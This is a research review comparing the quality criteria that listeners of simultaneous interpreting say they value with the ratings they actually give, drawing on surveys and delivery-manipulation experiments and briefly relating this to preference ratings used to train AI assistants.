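# Do people's stated quality criteria predict how they rate real outputs? Evidence from interpreting and AI assistants

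## What is compared: criteria people state and ratings they give

In simultaneous interpreting, an interpreter, usually sitting in a booth, translates a speech aloud a few seconds behind the speaker, and listeners hear the translation through headphones. International organisations and scientific congresses rely on it because it takes much less time than the older method, consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter waits for the speaker to pause.

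Since the 1980s, researchers have asked interpreters and audiences which qualities matter in an interpretation. They have also had people listen to interpretations and rate them. If the stated criteria predict the ratings, a listener who says that accuracy matters most and a pleasant voice hardly at all should give a high rating to an accurate interpreter with a dull voice. Comparing the two tests how well people know their own judgment. The same question has come up with AI assistants, which developers train partly on people's ratings and users steer with written instructions.

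### Why interpreting is a good test case

Most people at a conference put on headphones because they do not understand the speaker, so they usually cannot check the interpretation against the original. *Conference Interpreting* (Kurz, 2001), a review of listener surveys, cites two interpreting researchers on this problem. Daniel Gile argued that delegates can assess how the message is presented but may find fidelity hard to assess. Miriam Shlesinger pointed out that smooth delivery can hide a distorted or incomplete message, and that listeners may blame the interpreter for faults in the speech. Listeners hear the voice and hesitations directly, but they mostly have to take fidelity on trust, even though they say it is the quality they value most.

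Some audiences depend less on the interpretation. Kurz cites a Finnish survey in which many delegates understood English and used the interpretation as a support, much as people use television subtitles. Dependence may also affect ratings. *Listeners' perception of the quality of simultaneous interpreting* (2022) reports an experiment in which two groups of Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong heard the same recorded Cantonese interpretation, by an interpreter with a non-native accent. One group had a Russian source speech and the other an English one. On site, the group with the Russian speech rated the interpretation more favourably. In a remote setting, where listeners could not hear the original in the background, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

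Access to the original does not make a listener a reliable checker either. Gile's *Fidelity Assessment in Consecutive Interpretation* describes a classroom experiment in which the speaker and the student delegates missed some errors and reported others that the interpreter had not made. The number of errors they reported varied widely, but their overall fidelity ratings were similar. The interpreting was consecutive, which gives listeners more time than simultaneous interpreting does.

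Researchers have a transcript of the original speech and as much time as they want. They can record the same words twice, once in a lively voice and once in a monotone, and play the recordings to comparable groups. If the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to delivery. Few other services let anyone vary the delivery so cleanly while keeping the content the same.

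### The criteria

Most of this research goes back to a list of 16 criteria that Hildegund Bühler, of the University of Vienna, drew up in 1986. Forty-seven members of the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC), including six from its admissions committee, rated each criterion as highly important, important, less important or irrelevant. According to Pöchhacker's *Quality Research Revisited*, Bühler thought of these as criteria that members might apply when sponsoring a candidate for the association, so the list began as a professional's view of a colleague. Seven of the criteria concern the interpreter as a person or co-worker, such as poise, reliability and the ability to work in a team, and the other nine concern what listeners hear.

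| Criterion | Group | Can a listener judge it without the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Sense consistency with the original message | Content | No |
| Completeness | Content | No |
| Logical cohesion | Content | Yes, though the fault may be the speaker's |
| Correct terminology | Content | Largely, for a listener who knows the subject |
| Fluency of delivery | Delivery | Yes |
| Pleasant voice | Delivery | Yes |
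| Native accent | Delivery | Yes |
| Correct grammar | Between the two | Yes |
| Appropriate style | Between the two | Partly, since style should suit the speaker |

Content criteria are about what the interpreter conveys, and delivery criteria are about how the interpreter sounds. Bühler called all nine criteria "linguistic (semantic)". The distinction came from later researchers, who did not always divide the criteria in the same way. De Gregoris, in *The limits of expectations vs. assessment questionnaire-based surveys on simultaneous interpreting quality*, counts style as form, while a 2013 thesis he reviews lists it with cohesion and terminology as content. Grammar and style are both about wording, so a comparison of content with delivery is cleaner without them. Later researchers also added intonation, which is plainly a delivery criterion, to Bühler's list.

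### Asking about interpreting in general, and asking about one interpretation

In an expectation survey, researchers ask people how important each criterion is in general, apart from any particular output. The answers are people's stated priorities. Kurz began this work with audiences in 1989, when she asked 47 participants at a medical conference about eight of Bühler's nine criteria, all but style. She later added 29 people at a meeting on quality control and 48 at a Council of Europe meeting.

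In an assessment study, people rate an interpretation they have heard. In 1990, Gile had 23 delegates at a conference on genetic ophthalmology rate general quality, language, terminology, fidelity, and voice and delivery on five-point scales. Other researchers have used recordings they deliberately altered. Pöchhacker (2001), in *Quality Assessment in Conference and Community Interpreting*, makes the same distinction, separating research on an abstract event from research on a concrete one.

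Stated priorities are hard to measure because people tend to call nearly everything important. Delia Chiaro and Giuseppe Nocella criticised Bühler's survey for this in 2004 and had their own respondents rank the criteria instead. Pöchhacker replied that the share of "highly important" answers still separates Bühler's criteria well. Chiaro and Nocella also criticised Bühler for averaging such answers, but Pöchhacker pointed out that Bühler had reported percentages. He accepted the criticism for Kurz's 1993 study, which did average them, because nobody knows whether the step from "less important" to "important" is as large as the step from "important" to "highly important".

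Using relative importance, meaning how highly a person rates a criterion compared with their other answers, seems to make a practical difference. In a survey of zoo visitors, *The value of self-stated attribute importance to overall satisfaction* found that relative importance improved the prediction of overall satisfaction, while absolute importance made it worse.

Ratings of quality also differ from ratings of importance. In a 1995 Italian study reviewed by De Gregoris, conference participants rated terminology 4.5 out of 5 for importance and 3.8 for quality in the interpretation they had just heard. The 3.8 describes that interpreter's terminology, but it does not show how much terminology affected the participants' overall opinion. To find that out, a researcher needs to relate their terminology ratings to their overall ratings.

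### An overall rating as a weighted sum

Gile described interpretation quality as a "subjectively weighted sum" of components such as fidelity, voice and terminology, all as the assessor perceives them. Written out, the idea is

y = a + Σ bₖxₖ

Here y is the overall rating, xₖ is the score on criterion k, and a is a constant. The derived weight of criterion k, bₖ, is the number of points the overall rating rises when the score on k rises by one point and the other scores stay the same. Researchers estimate bₖ from the ratings, usually by regression, without asking anyone which criteria matter.

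Suppose the equation for one audience is y = 1 + 0.3 × fidelity + 0.6 × fluency, with scores from 1 to 10. An interpreter who scores 8 for fidelity and 4 for fluency gets 1 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 5.8. A colleague who scores 5 for fidelity and 8 for fluency gets 1 + 1.5 + 4.8 = 7.3, and so ranks higher regardless of which criteria the audience stated on a questionnaire beforehand.

Gile also remarked that much of the early survey work, including Bühler's and Kurz's, aimed to measure these weights. But an expectation survey collects people's reports of their weights, and those reports could be wrong. Derived weights also have weaknesses. If every interpretation in a study is equally faithful, fidelity cannot explain any difference in the ratings, so researchers cannot estimate its weight. Airline passengers, for example, may sincerely put safety first and still rate their flights by legroom, because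 all the flights landed safely. The result also depends on whether xₖ is the listener's own fidelity score or a researcher's count of errors, because a listener can give great weight to the fidelity she perceives but perceive it inaccurately.

### Four things "predict" can mean

The question "do stated criteria predict ratings?" consists of four separate questions. The interpreting examples below use invented numbers.

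The simplest comparison is whether the stated priorities and the derived weights fall in the same order. Suppose an audience ranks fidelity above fluency and fluency above voice. If the derived weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the orders match. If they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the orders differ and the audience has misdescribed its priorities. Market researchers have long made this comparison. In *Stated‐importance versus derived‐importance customer satisfaction measurement*, Chu found that rooms and employees were the most important factors by either method. The satisfaction index still differed, at 79.1 percent with stated importance and 57.4 percent with derived importance.

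Another question is whether people who say they care more about a criterion give it more weight than other people do. Suppose Ana rates the importance of terminology at 9 out of 10 and Ben rates it at 4. Both hear an interpreter who gets technical terms wrong, and both take three points off the terminology score. Ana's overall rating drops by 1.5 points and Ben's by 0.6, so her weight is 0.5 and his is 0.2. Their stated importance correctly predicted which of them would give terminology more weight. This can happen even if both say terminology matters more than fluency but give fluency more weight in their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests for this relationship in ratings of AI assistants by letting each person's weight be bₖ + gₖsₖ, where sₖ is the importance that person states for attribute k. If gₖ is above zero, people who say they care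 more about the attribute tend to give it more weight. The paper measures sₖ relative to the person's other answers, which leaves out 33 of the 1,396 participants because they gave all seven attributes the same importance.

Listing criteria with separate importance scores also means assuming that a change in one criterion does not affect the ratings of the others. Suppose an interpreter records the same text twice, once in a lively voice and once in a monotone. Listeners to the lively version give 8 for voice and 8 for fidelity. If listeners to the monotone version give 4 for voice but still 8 for fidelity, the assumption holds. If they also lower fidelity to 6, it fails, because the words were identical. Psychologists call this spread of an impression from one quality to another the halo effect.

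Such a spread can make the weights themselves misleading. Suppose voice has a weight of 0.1 and fidelity a weight of 0.6. The monotone then lowers the interpreter's overall rating by 1.6 points, 0.4 through the voice score and 1.2 through the fidelity score. Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that listeners care about fidelity and hardly about voice, exactly as they say, and would miss that three quarters of the drop caused by the dull voice came through the fidelity score.

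The last meaning is practical and concerns whether stated priorities improve a forecast of what a person will choose next. A conference organiser who knows only which of two interpreters most people prefer guesses Ana's choice correctly 65 times in 100. If reading her questionnaire raises that to 72, the questionnaire helped. If the figure stays at 65, the questionnaire did not improve the forecast, even if every answer was sincere. Ana may weight terminology more than others do and still choose as they do nearly every time, because the difference is too small to change her choice.

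*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports a forecasting comparison of this kind, using choices between lotteries. Each of the 267 participants made 13 choices and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, then made 13 new choices themselves. An AI model forecast 74 percent of the new choices correctly when given a person's earlier choices, and 71 percent when given the written instructions instead.

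### Why both kinds of evidence matter for AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants have people rate or compare answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The assistant therefore learns to produce what raters reward, whether or not they know they are rewarding it. In ratings from PRISM, a public collection of people's conversations with AI models, *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that being more verbose was the most strongly encouraged trait, at 0.26 on the toolkit's scale, compared with 0.13 for being more factually correct. Assistants also work from written instructions. Chen and colleagues note that settings pages invite users to describe what they want, typically in broad words such as accurate, safe or concise. Such a description is a preference specification, an account of what a person or group wants an assistant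 to do, and is the counterpart of the expectation survey in interpreting. Like people who rely on interpreters, users of assistants often cannot easily check what they receive, since many ask a question because they do not know the answer.

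## The case that users' stated criteria are a sound guide to quality

Organisers hire interpreters so that an audience can follow a speech. For Kurz it follows that the audience decides what counts as good interpreting. She borrows her definition from marketing textbooks, in which customers are dissatisfied when a service falls short of what they expected, satisfied when it matches and delighted when it does better:

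quality = actual service − expected service

On this definition, an interpretation has no quality independent of its listeners. A diplomat who wants every nuance and an engineer who wants the technical terms can hear the same interpretation, judge it differently, and both be right. Kurz accepts this and concludes that interpreters have to find out what their audiences expect, which is the purpose of the surveys.

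Kurz's view also helps answer the problem that listeners cannot check an interpretation against the original. Shlesinger once asked whether clients know what is good for them. Kurz answered that clients have expectations whether they know it or not, that interpreters should try to meet them, and that the profession should explain why when an expectation is unreasonable. One can go further than Kurz and argue that delegates may want fidelity even if they cannot verify it, just as a patient who cannot judge a surgeon's technique can still be right when she says she cares more about it than about the surgeon's manner.

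Gap analysis puts the formula into practice. A provider asks customers what they expect of each feature and how they found the service, subtracts one answer from the other, and works on the largest shortfall. In their 1995 Italian study, Mack and Cattaruzza collected such ratings from 58 participants at five meetings, and De Gregoris reports the results for six features. Participants rated the interpretation lowest on accuracy and terminology, both at 3.8 out of 5. Terminology fell 0.7 below its importance rating and accuracy only 0.3, while fluency and pleasant rhythm each exceeded theirs by 0.3. By this measure, an interpreter should work on terminology first, which the experience ratings alone would not have shown because terminology and accuracy scored the same.

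The subtraction has a weakness, though, because most of the user surveys measured importance, which is not quite the "expected service" in the formula. Someone who rates the importance of terminology at 4.5 is not predicting that its quality will be 4.5. A listener may think a pleasant voice trivial and still expect one, because every interpreter she has heard had one. Kurz herself treats importance as expectation when she reasons that interpreters, who rate the criteria as more important than delegates do, would exceed delegates' expectations if they met their own standards.

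### What users say they want

Kurz asked all three of her audiences to rate how important the same eight criteria were. In 1995 she and Pöchhacker asked 19 representatives of Austrian and German television organisations to rate them for live interpreting on air. The means below come from De Gregoris and are rounded to one decimal place, on a scale where 4 means "highly important".

| Criterion | Doctors (47) | Engineers (29) | Council of Europe delegates (48) | Television professionals (19) |
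|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense consistency | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Logical cohesion | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Correct terminology | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Completeness | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Fluency | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Pleasant voice | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Correct grammar | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Native accent | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

(De Gregoris prints 3.53 for the television professionals' view of completeness, but he also ranks it last of the eight and gives an overall mean of 3.22. Both fit 2.53, so the 3 is probably a misprint.)

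The engineers ranked sense consistency first, the doctors tied it with cohesion for first, and the delegates ranked it second, after terminology. The doctors and delegates ranked native accent last, and the engineers ranked it second to last, above grammar.

Averages of a four-point scale are open to question because, as noted earlier, nobody knows how far apart the points are. Pöchhacker therefore went back to Kurz's original questionnaires and used tests that rely only on the order of the points. The three audiences differed significantly on five criteria: fluency, cohesion, completeness, grammar and terminology. They did not differ significantly on sense consistency, which had the highest overall mean, or on voice and accent, two delivery criteria near the bottom. With only 29 engineers, however, the tests could have missed a real difference. Sense consistency was highly important to 67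 percent of the engineers, against 83 percent of the doctors, but it was still the engineers' top criterion by a wide margin.

Other researchers, using different methods, found much the same order. Kopczynski (1994), in *Quality in conference interpreting*, surveyed 57 Polish users of interpreting (20 from the humanities, 23 from science and technology, and 14 diplomats) and found that they put content before form and were most annoyed by wrong terminology. They had to choose and rank the most important functions of interpreting, so they could not call everything important. Downie (2015), in *What Every Client Wants?*, a critical review of research on clients' expectations, reports that between 70 and 80 percent of each group in Kopczynski's survey put the detailed content of the speech first, and at least 60 percent put terminological precision second. Opinions were divided only on third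 place, among style, grammar and fluency.

Eighty-seven people, most of them students, answered Marrone's 1993 survey at a lecture on constitutional law interpreted consecutively from German into Italian. Complete transmission of the message scored 216 points, style and terminology 165, and intonation and delivery 137.

The largest survey is Peter Moser's *Expectations of users of conference interpretation*, commissioned by AIIC, the interpreters' association. Interpreters conducted 201 interviews at 84 meetings where the respondents were using the service. The questionnaire included both open questions and lists. Faithfulness to the original was the expectation that users most often raised unprompted, and experienced users put a match in content well ahead of everything else.

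None of these groups dismissed delivery. Fluency averages about 3 ("important") in Kurz's surveys. Moser's interviewees wanted a lively voice and found monotony, long pauses and lagging behind the speaker irritating. They were fairly indifferent only to accent. Users say content comes first, but this does not imply that they will overlook bad delivery, and a fair test of their stated priorities has to take that into account.

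### How the answers vary with the setting

People's stated criteria vary with where they use interpreting, which would be unlikely if they were only reciting the idea that content matters. The television professionals are the clearest example. They ranked a pleasant voice third, rating it a full point higher than the engineers and delegates did, and ranked completeness last. Viewers of live television may care as much about how an interview sounds as about its details, and a broadcaster can do without a subordinate clause more easily than a good voice. However, these 19 people were broadcasters speaking about their viewers, and nobody asked the viewers. Film audiences lean the same way, since people in two surveys at Italian film festivals that De Gregoris reviews put the general content of the dialogue first and fluency second.

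The Council of Europe delegates' interest in terminology also looks sensible given the topic of their meeting. Pöchhacker checked the programme and found that the meeting was about the equivalence of school and university qualifications in different countries. At such a meeting, the name of a certificate can be the whole point of a sentence. But this was the third explanation offered for high ratings of terminology. When the doctors rated it highly in 1989, Kurz suggested that this might be a feature of medical and other highly technical conferences. Her later surveys were partly a test of that idea, and terminology was rated highest at the least technical of the three meetings. Kurz then pointed to the special vocabulary of international organisations, and Pöchhacker to the meeting's topic. Each explanation is plausible, but the results give little support to a theory that can explain any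 result after the fact.

Vuorikoski's survey of 177 people at five seminars in Finland raises the same difficulty. Respondents ranked a well-informed interpreter first, ease of following second, fluency third and accuracy only fourth. Many of them understood English, so they may have needed accuracy from the interpreter less. But people who can hear both the speaker's mistakes and the interpreter's could equally be expected to care about accuracy more.

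Moser's survey is better evidence here because he used one questionnaire at all 84 meetings. Users at technical meetings gave terminology more importance than users at general ones did. They insisted less on completeness when the meeting was less technical, and more strongly wanted the interpreter to concentrate on essentials when it was larger. Otherwise, the importance of the main criteria stayed largely the same. This is roughly what one would expect from people who have stable priorities and adjust them to the occasion. The 201 interviews average little more than two per meeting, so they show a pattern only across types of meeting, and Downie rightly warns against drawing conclusions from them about any particular conference.

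### What could be wrong with the questionnaires

Ratings that cluster near the top of the scale barely distinguish one criterion from another. In Mack and Cattaruzza's study, nearly all the average importance scores lay between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5, and Downie concludes that the questionnaire could not detect real differences in what clients wanted. That criticism is fair for their study but applies less well to Kurz's, where the means run from 2.0 to 3.7 on a shorter scale. It also doesn't explain why content ranked first when Kopczynski made people choose. Pöchhacker recommends having people rate every criterion and then rank the most important three or five, because people find it hard to rank more than five or six things reliably.

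The order in which a questionnaire lists criteria can also influence the answers. Philip Macdonald, an interpreter writing in *Expertise in Conference Interpreting* (2013), a special issue of The Interpreters' Newsletter, points out that questionnaires usually list fidelity at or near the top, and cites survey research in which people were more likely to select the options they read first. Kurz's results don't fit this pattern. Her list began with native accent, followed by voice and fluency, with sense consistency fifth, yet native accent received some of the lowest ratings. Two of the other surveys fit Macdonald's suspicion better. Marrone listed completeness, then style and terminology, then delivery, and his audience ranked them in that order. Kopczynski's list began with content and then terminological precision, which was also the order of the results, although he had first asked people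 to answer in their own words.

The criteria researchers leave off a list also matter. Chiaro and Nocella argue in *Looking Quality Research in the Eye* that questionnaire design should begin with in-depth interviews or focus groups, and that interpreting researchers have underestimated this work. Kurz took her eight criteria from Bühler's list for judging colleagues. Mack and Cattaruzza suspected that such categories mean little to listeners in everyday life. Users in Moser's interviews said they wanted the interpreter to keep up with the speaker and finish sentences, and neither is among Kurz's eight criteria, which suggests her list was incomplete.

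People may also agree on a word without agreeing on what they want. Andres surveyed 49 potential users of consecutive interpreting in 2000, and 96 percent of them called completeness, correct terminology and clarity important or very important. Yet 75 percent favoured the interpreter concentrating on essentials. These figures are consistent only if "complete" means something like "with nothing that matters left out", a much looser standard than a researcher counting omissions would apply. Downie describes a similar finding by Ebru Diriker, who interviewed users at a conference in Turkey. Nearly all wanted fidelity to the speaker's meaning, but they understood quite different things by it.

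Even the translation of an item can change its score. Kurz let the doctors and engineers answer in English or German. Pöchhacker compared the two versions and found that, in both groups, people who answered in English rated completeness significantly higher. The English item read "completeness of interpretation", while the German one asked about a complete rendition of the original. The Council of Europe delegates, who rated completeness highest of the three audiences, had only the English version, so its wording may partly explain their high rating.

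### The respectable answer

A more damaging objection is that people may say what they think a serious person ought to say. Garzone reached that conclusion in a small study, reviewed by De Gregoris, from interviews in which respondents explained why they had rated voice and fluency low in importance. According to Downie, such answers probably come from interpreters, who publicly describe their work as the neutral transfer of meaning. Clients who have given the matter little thought repeat that description.

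He draws on surveys by Şeyda Eraslan, who distinguished this stereotyped role from the one clients want at a particular event. Most of her respondents wanted the interpreter to be "absolutely neutral and uninvolved", but most also wanted the interpreter to correct the speaker's mistakes and add explanations. Kopczynski had found the same combination among his Polish users, who preferred a "ghost" but allowed some intrusions. If general questions bring out a stereotype about neutrality, they may also bring out one about content.

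This makes the surveys' agreement with one another weaker evidence. Doctors, diplomats and law students might all put content first because they want it most, or equally because they share the same idea of what an interpreter is for. Surveying another audience or changing the question format does little to show which explanation is right. Moser's open questions do not help much either, because the respectable answer comes to mind first and the people asking were interpreters. Macdonald cites market research in which satisfaction ratings given aloud differed by 10 to 12 percent from those people filled in themselves.

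A shared stereotype does not easily explain why users' criteria vary with setting, such as why broadcasters put voice third or why users at technical meetings give more weight to terminology than users at general ones. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Kurz's view, in which people can report how their needs change from one occasion to another. It gives weaker support to the claim that they can report how much content and delivery matter to them when they listen.

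### Whether satisfaction is the right thing to measure

Macdonald also rejects the definition of quality behind the surveys. His children consider the Big Mac outstanding, and if quality means meeting or exceeding expectations, he would have to agree, even though advertising created the craving that the hamburger satisfies. Kurz has a partial answer. She wants the profession to explain to clients why it cannot meet unreasonable demands, and she writes that users' perceptions can never be the only criterion of quality. But calling a demand unreasonable requires some standard other than what the client expects, and her formula doesn't include one. Under that formula, an interpreter could also raise quality by persuading the audience beforehand to expect very little.

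Macdonald's other examples come from marketing, where satisfaction has poorly predicted what customers do next. According to one author he cites, 60 percent of customers who left a company had been very or extremely satisfied with it. Among owners of one make of car, 89 percent said they were very satisfied and 67 percent intended to buy the same make again, but fewer than 20 percent did. He adds that people who look back on a conference remember its best or worst moments and its end, so a questionnaire on the last afternoon does not measure their experience of listening over two days. These findings are stronger evidence against satisfaction scores than against stated criteria, because a customer can wrongly predict which car she will buy next and still know that she wants a reliable one.

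Both have a problem with who answers. Macdonald notes that researchers usually question people who are wearing the headphones, though Moser is an exception, so they miss anyone who has given up on interpreters. If some people gave up because a droning voice exhausted them, the surveys will understate how much delivery matters. It is also not known how many questionnaires Kurz handed out. Pöchhacker regrets this and points to Mack and Cattaruzza, who got back 80 to 90 percent of their questionnaires at meetings where the organisers had announced the survey, and about 25 percent elsewhere. But announcing a survey can also lower the ratings. In an experiment Macdonald cites, customers who knew in advance that they would have to rate a service rated it less favourably.

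Macdonald would keep the surveys. He thinks they can yield useful information if researchers remember their flaws, and that they at least show that interpreters care what their listeners think. Downie's stronger defence is that clients act on their expectations, reasonable or not, and that whether they feel they got what they expected probably matters more in negotiations over pay and working conditions than any expert analysis of the transcript. On this argument, interpreters have good reason to study expectations even if an audience's questionnaire answers predict its ratings poorly.

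No expectation survey can show whether stated criteria predict ratings poorly. In *User expectations research revisited*, a review of the methods used in these surveys, Liu (2023) therefore argues for including users' actual experience. One of the earliest studies to do so, Gile's at an ophthalmology conference, supported Kurz's findings fairly well. Voice and delivery got the worst ratings of any component, with 31 percent of the delegates rating them medium or poor, against 9 percent for fidelity. Still, 90 percent called the general quality good or very good. Gile suggested that scientists might be less sensitive to voice and intonation than other audiences, as Kurz's doctors had said of themselves the year before. But only 23 people answered, and nearly all of them were content with what they had heard. They also heard the wording and the voice together, so Gile could not tell how they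 would have rated the same words in a worse voice.

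## The case that delivery drives what listeners reward

In the 1990s, a group at the University of Granada began to separate the effect of voice from that of wording by playing listeners the same words with better and worse delivery. Researchers in Italy, Austria and Hong Kong have since run similar experiments. These experiments are the main support for the view, opposed to Kurz's, that listeners ask for accuracy but largely reward good delivery, and that they mark a badly delivered interpretation down even on accuracy.

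### The monotonous interpreter

Collados Aís's *La evaluación de la calidad en interpretación simultánea* (1998) compared three videos of the same German speech, each with an interpretation played over it. A later Granada thesis, García Becerra's *La incidencia de las primeras impresiones en la evaluación de la calidad* (2012), describes how the three differed.

| Version | Intonation | Content |
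|---|---|---|
| Monotonous | Flat | Accurate |
| Inaccurate | Not monotonous | Errors in meaning |
| Control | Not monotonous | Accurate |

The monotonous version differed from the control only in intonation. The inaccurate version also allowed a comparison between an accurate but monotonous interpreter and a livelier one who made mistakes.

Law teachers, who stood in for a specialist audience, and professional interpreters rated the videos. In the accompanying survey, both groups had ranked conveying the meaning accurately first and logical cohesion second. Both ranked intonation eighth of ten criteria, ahead of only voice and accent. If those rankings had predicted the ratings, the flat intonation should have lowered the interpreter's ratings only slightly.

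Collados Aís (2016) reports in *La entonación monótona y la calidad de la interpretación simultánea*, a summary of the experiment, that the interpreter's monotonous intonation strongly lowered her overall rating and her ratings on the other criteria, including content. Listeners also thought she was less reliable and less professional. According to García Becerra, users and interpreters both seemed to pay more attention to delivery than to content, and neither group judged the interpretation well.

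*Quality Assessment and Intonation in Simultaneous Interpreting* (Collados Aís, 2016) gives an idea of how large the effect is. Collados Aís played the monotonous version and the control to 18 new listeners, all teachers, researchers or students at the University of Granada, including several specialists in speech or interpreting. They also heard two real interpretations from the European Parliament, which six interpreting specialists had judged the most and least monotonous of 30. The scores are out of 5, and "attitude" means how the interpreter seemed to approach the job.

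| Interpretation | Intonation | Overall | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.21 | 4.05 | 4.11 |
| Monotonous version | 2.26 | 2.84 | 2.42 |
| Parliament, least monotonous | 4.00 | 3.92 | 3.97 |
| Parliament, most monotonous | 2.92 | 3.26 | 3.17 |

In both pairs, the overall rating drops by about 0.6 points for every point lost on intonation, which is a large drop for a criterion that ranks near the bottom in surveys. But the two Parliament recordings could also differ in content, so only the first pair isolates intonation. The same people also heard all four recordings, which makes a flat voice easier to notice than it would be at a conference with one interpreter.

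These 18 listeners did not rate accuracy. In an experiment on listening order, other listeners gave the same two versions nearly equal accuracy scores, although they rated the monotonous version more than three points lower on intonation. So flat intonation can lower the overall rating while barely changing the accuracy rating. The 1998 finding that it lowers both needed to be replicated.

### One criterion at a time

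The Granada group repeated it as part of a much larger programme, published in 2007. They made a control video and 11 others, each spoiling a different criterion. De Gregoris lists the changes. For fluency, they altered the speed and added false starts and self-corrections. They made the voice more nasal, gave the interpreter a German accent, and added grammatical mistakes that German speakers often make in Spanish. They replaced legal terms with everyday words and removed or reversed the connectives that hold an argument together. For accuracy, they distorted pieces of information, and for completeness, they left some out.

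The raters were 164 university teachers of law. A comparable group of 197, not necessarily the same people, answered a questionnaire about how important the 11 criteria were. They put cohesion first, accurate transmission second and fluency fifth, with intonation, voice and accent at the bottom.

The accuracy ratings are the strongest evidence for the delivery view. The video with distorted information scored 4.33 out of 5 for accurate transmission, while the disfluent one scored 3. False starts and self-corrections therefore lowered the interpreter's accuracy rating more than real inaccuracies did.

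The ratings seem to depend on what listeners can hear at least as much as on what they value, so they don't show that law teachers care more about fluency than about truth. The teachers could all hear the false starts but, like most audiences, could hardly check the facts against the original. De Gregoris reports that they noticed every change to delivery but had trouble noticing the changes to content. Among the videos with spoiled content, the one with damaged cohesion received the lowest score, and cohesion is the content criterion a listener can best judge without the original.

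Influence also ran in the other direction. Damaged cohesion lowered the ratings for fluency and diction, although the group had changed neither. An argument that jumps about may sound hesitant even when the interpreter never hesitates. This result fits better with the idea that listeners form a general impression, which any audible fault can spoil, than with the idea that they judge delivery and their content scores merely follow it.

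A few other results are hard to interpret. The video whose style was meant to be worse scored higher than the control, so either the change improved the style or the teachers had a different idea of good style from the researchers. García Becerra notes that users had difficulty understanding several of the terms, including style, diction and grammaticality. If each teacher watched only one video, each version had fewer than 14 raters on average, and a few severe markers could move a mean by half a point.

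### The intonation result that did not repeat

One of the 12 videos was monotonous, and the law teachers who rated them were very similar to those of 1998. They recognised the flat intonation, but this time Collados Aís could not confirm that it lowered their other ratings. De Gregoris reports instead that intonation affected perceived overall quality in 2007, as every other delivery criterion did. Collados Aís's account is safer to follow because she coordinated the programme and was reporting a result that went against her own earlier finding.

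Her explanation starts from the other videos, in which intonation was not rated well either. She went back to two earlier experiments with the same control interpretation and found that intonation had the lowest rating of any criterion there too. This may be because users stereotype interpreters as somewhat monotonous, as focus groups in 2009 suggested. If people expect a flat voice, they may not mark an interpreter down much for having one, and a lively interpreter would be a pleasant surprise.

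Some later evidence is consistent with this. She gave 15 teachers at the University of Jaén a questionnaire about intonation alone, and they answered that monotony was very common in simultaneous interpreting. The six specialists who rated the 30 Parliament recordings gave intonation an average of 2.82, the lowest score of any item, compared with 3.55 for accurate transmission. Even the five interpretations they found least monotonous averaged 3.28 for intonation, compared with 3.97 for accuracy.

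However, one of the two earlier experiments was the 1998 one, and if listeners already thought poorly of the control's intonation then, low expectations cannot explain why monotony mattered in 1998 but not in 2007. Not all listeners find the control dull, either, since the 18 at Granada rated its intonation 4.21, higher than they rated it overall. With groups this small, chance alone could explain the difference between the 1998 and 2007 results.

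Holub's *Does Intonation Matter?* (2010), an experiment in Vienna, gives firmer evidence that intonation matters because it altered the intonation of a recording and left its other features unchanged. Most researchers have instead asked someone to speak monotonously, and that person may also slow down, pause differently or sound tired. A panel of experts checked Holub's material, and randomly assigned groups heard it in a simulated conference. Monotony lowered the listeners' assessment of the interpreter. Pöchhacker and Cornelia Zwischenberger ran a similar comparison in a web survey of AIIC members. Those who heard an extract with the intonation flattened by computer gave it lower ratings than those who heard the original.

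The size of the penalty may depend on the audience. Collados Aís found in 2010 that people from the natural sciences were less sensitive to intonation than people from the humanities, both in their stated expectations and in their ratings of an interpretation. Gile had suspected the same of the ophthalmologists in his study. The finding also gives the questionnaires some support, because the group that said it cared less about intonation did react to it less. People can be right that a dull voice affects them less than it affects others even if they misjudge how much it affects them.

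### Silences and foreign accents

Fluency usually ranks highest among the delivery criteria in the surveys. Macarena Pradas Macías, also at Granada, studied one part of it, the silent pause. She added silences two to six seconds long to German–Spanish interpretations, in two different amounts, and collected expectations and ratings from 43 expert users. After six seconds of silence, a listener wearing headphones may start to wonder whether the equipment has failed.

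The versions with added pauses received lower average fluency ratings than the control, but the differences were not statistically significant. Because the pauses did not clearly lower even the fluency ratings, which they were meant to affect, the experiment provides little evidence about whether they lowered ratings on other criteria. García Becerra therefore goes too far in presenting it as confirmation that delivery weighs more in ratings than people admit in surveys.

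Accent is a more demanding test because survey respondents ranked it so low. Law teachers put it last in 1998 and 2007, and it had the lowest average across Kurz's three audiences. In 2013, Andrew Cheung published an experiment in which native Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong each heard one of three simultaneous interpretations into Cantonese. The interpretations differed only in the interpreter's accent, which was native, Mandarin or English. Cheung assigned listeners at random and told them to expect a comprehension test so that they would pay attention.

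Both groups that heard a foreign accent gave lower ratings on all ten questions about quality, an unusually uniform result for this literature. According to García Becerra, a 2003 experiment by Cheung had already pointed to possible links between a non-native accent and lower ratings for fluency, rhythm, completeness and coherence, even though an accent cannot make an interpretation less complete.

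The listeners' comments in the 2013 experiment suggested three reasons for the low ratings. Some listeners had to work harder to understand the interpreter, some seemed to hold unfavourable stereotypes about speakers with that accent, and some felt threatened by an outsider who could interpret into their language. The first is a complaint about the service, and a conference organiser might reasonably respond by hiring someone easier to follow. The other two concern the listeners' attitudes to a group of people.

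Beliefs about the interpreter can change a rating even when the sound stays the same. In another experiment, two groups of Mandarin speakers watched a speech by President Obama with the same Mandarin interpretation by a non-native speaker. One group saw a photograph of a Chinese-looking man beside the video, and the other saw a man who did not look Chinese. Those who believed the interpreter was not Chinese rated the interpretation more favourably, presumably because they expected less of his Mandarin. So part of the apparent penalty for accent may be a penalty for not sounding as the listener expected, which is consistent with Kurz's formula.

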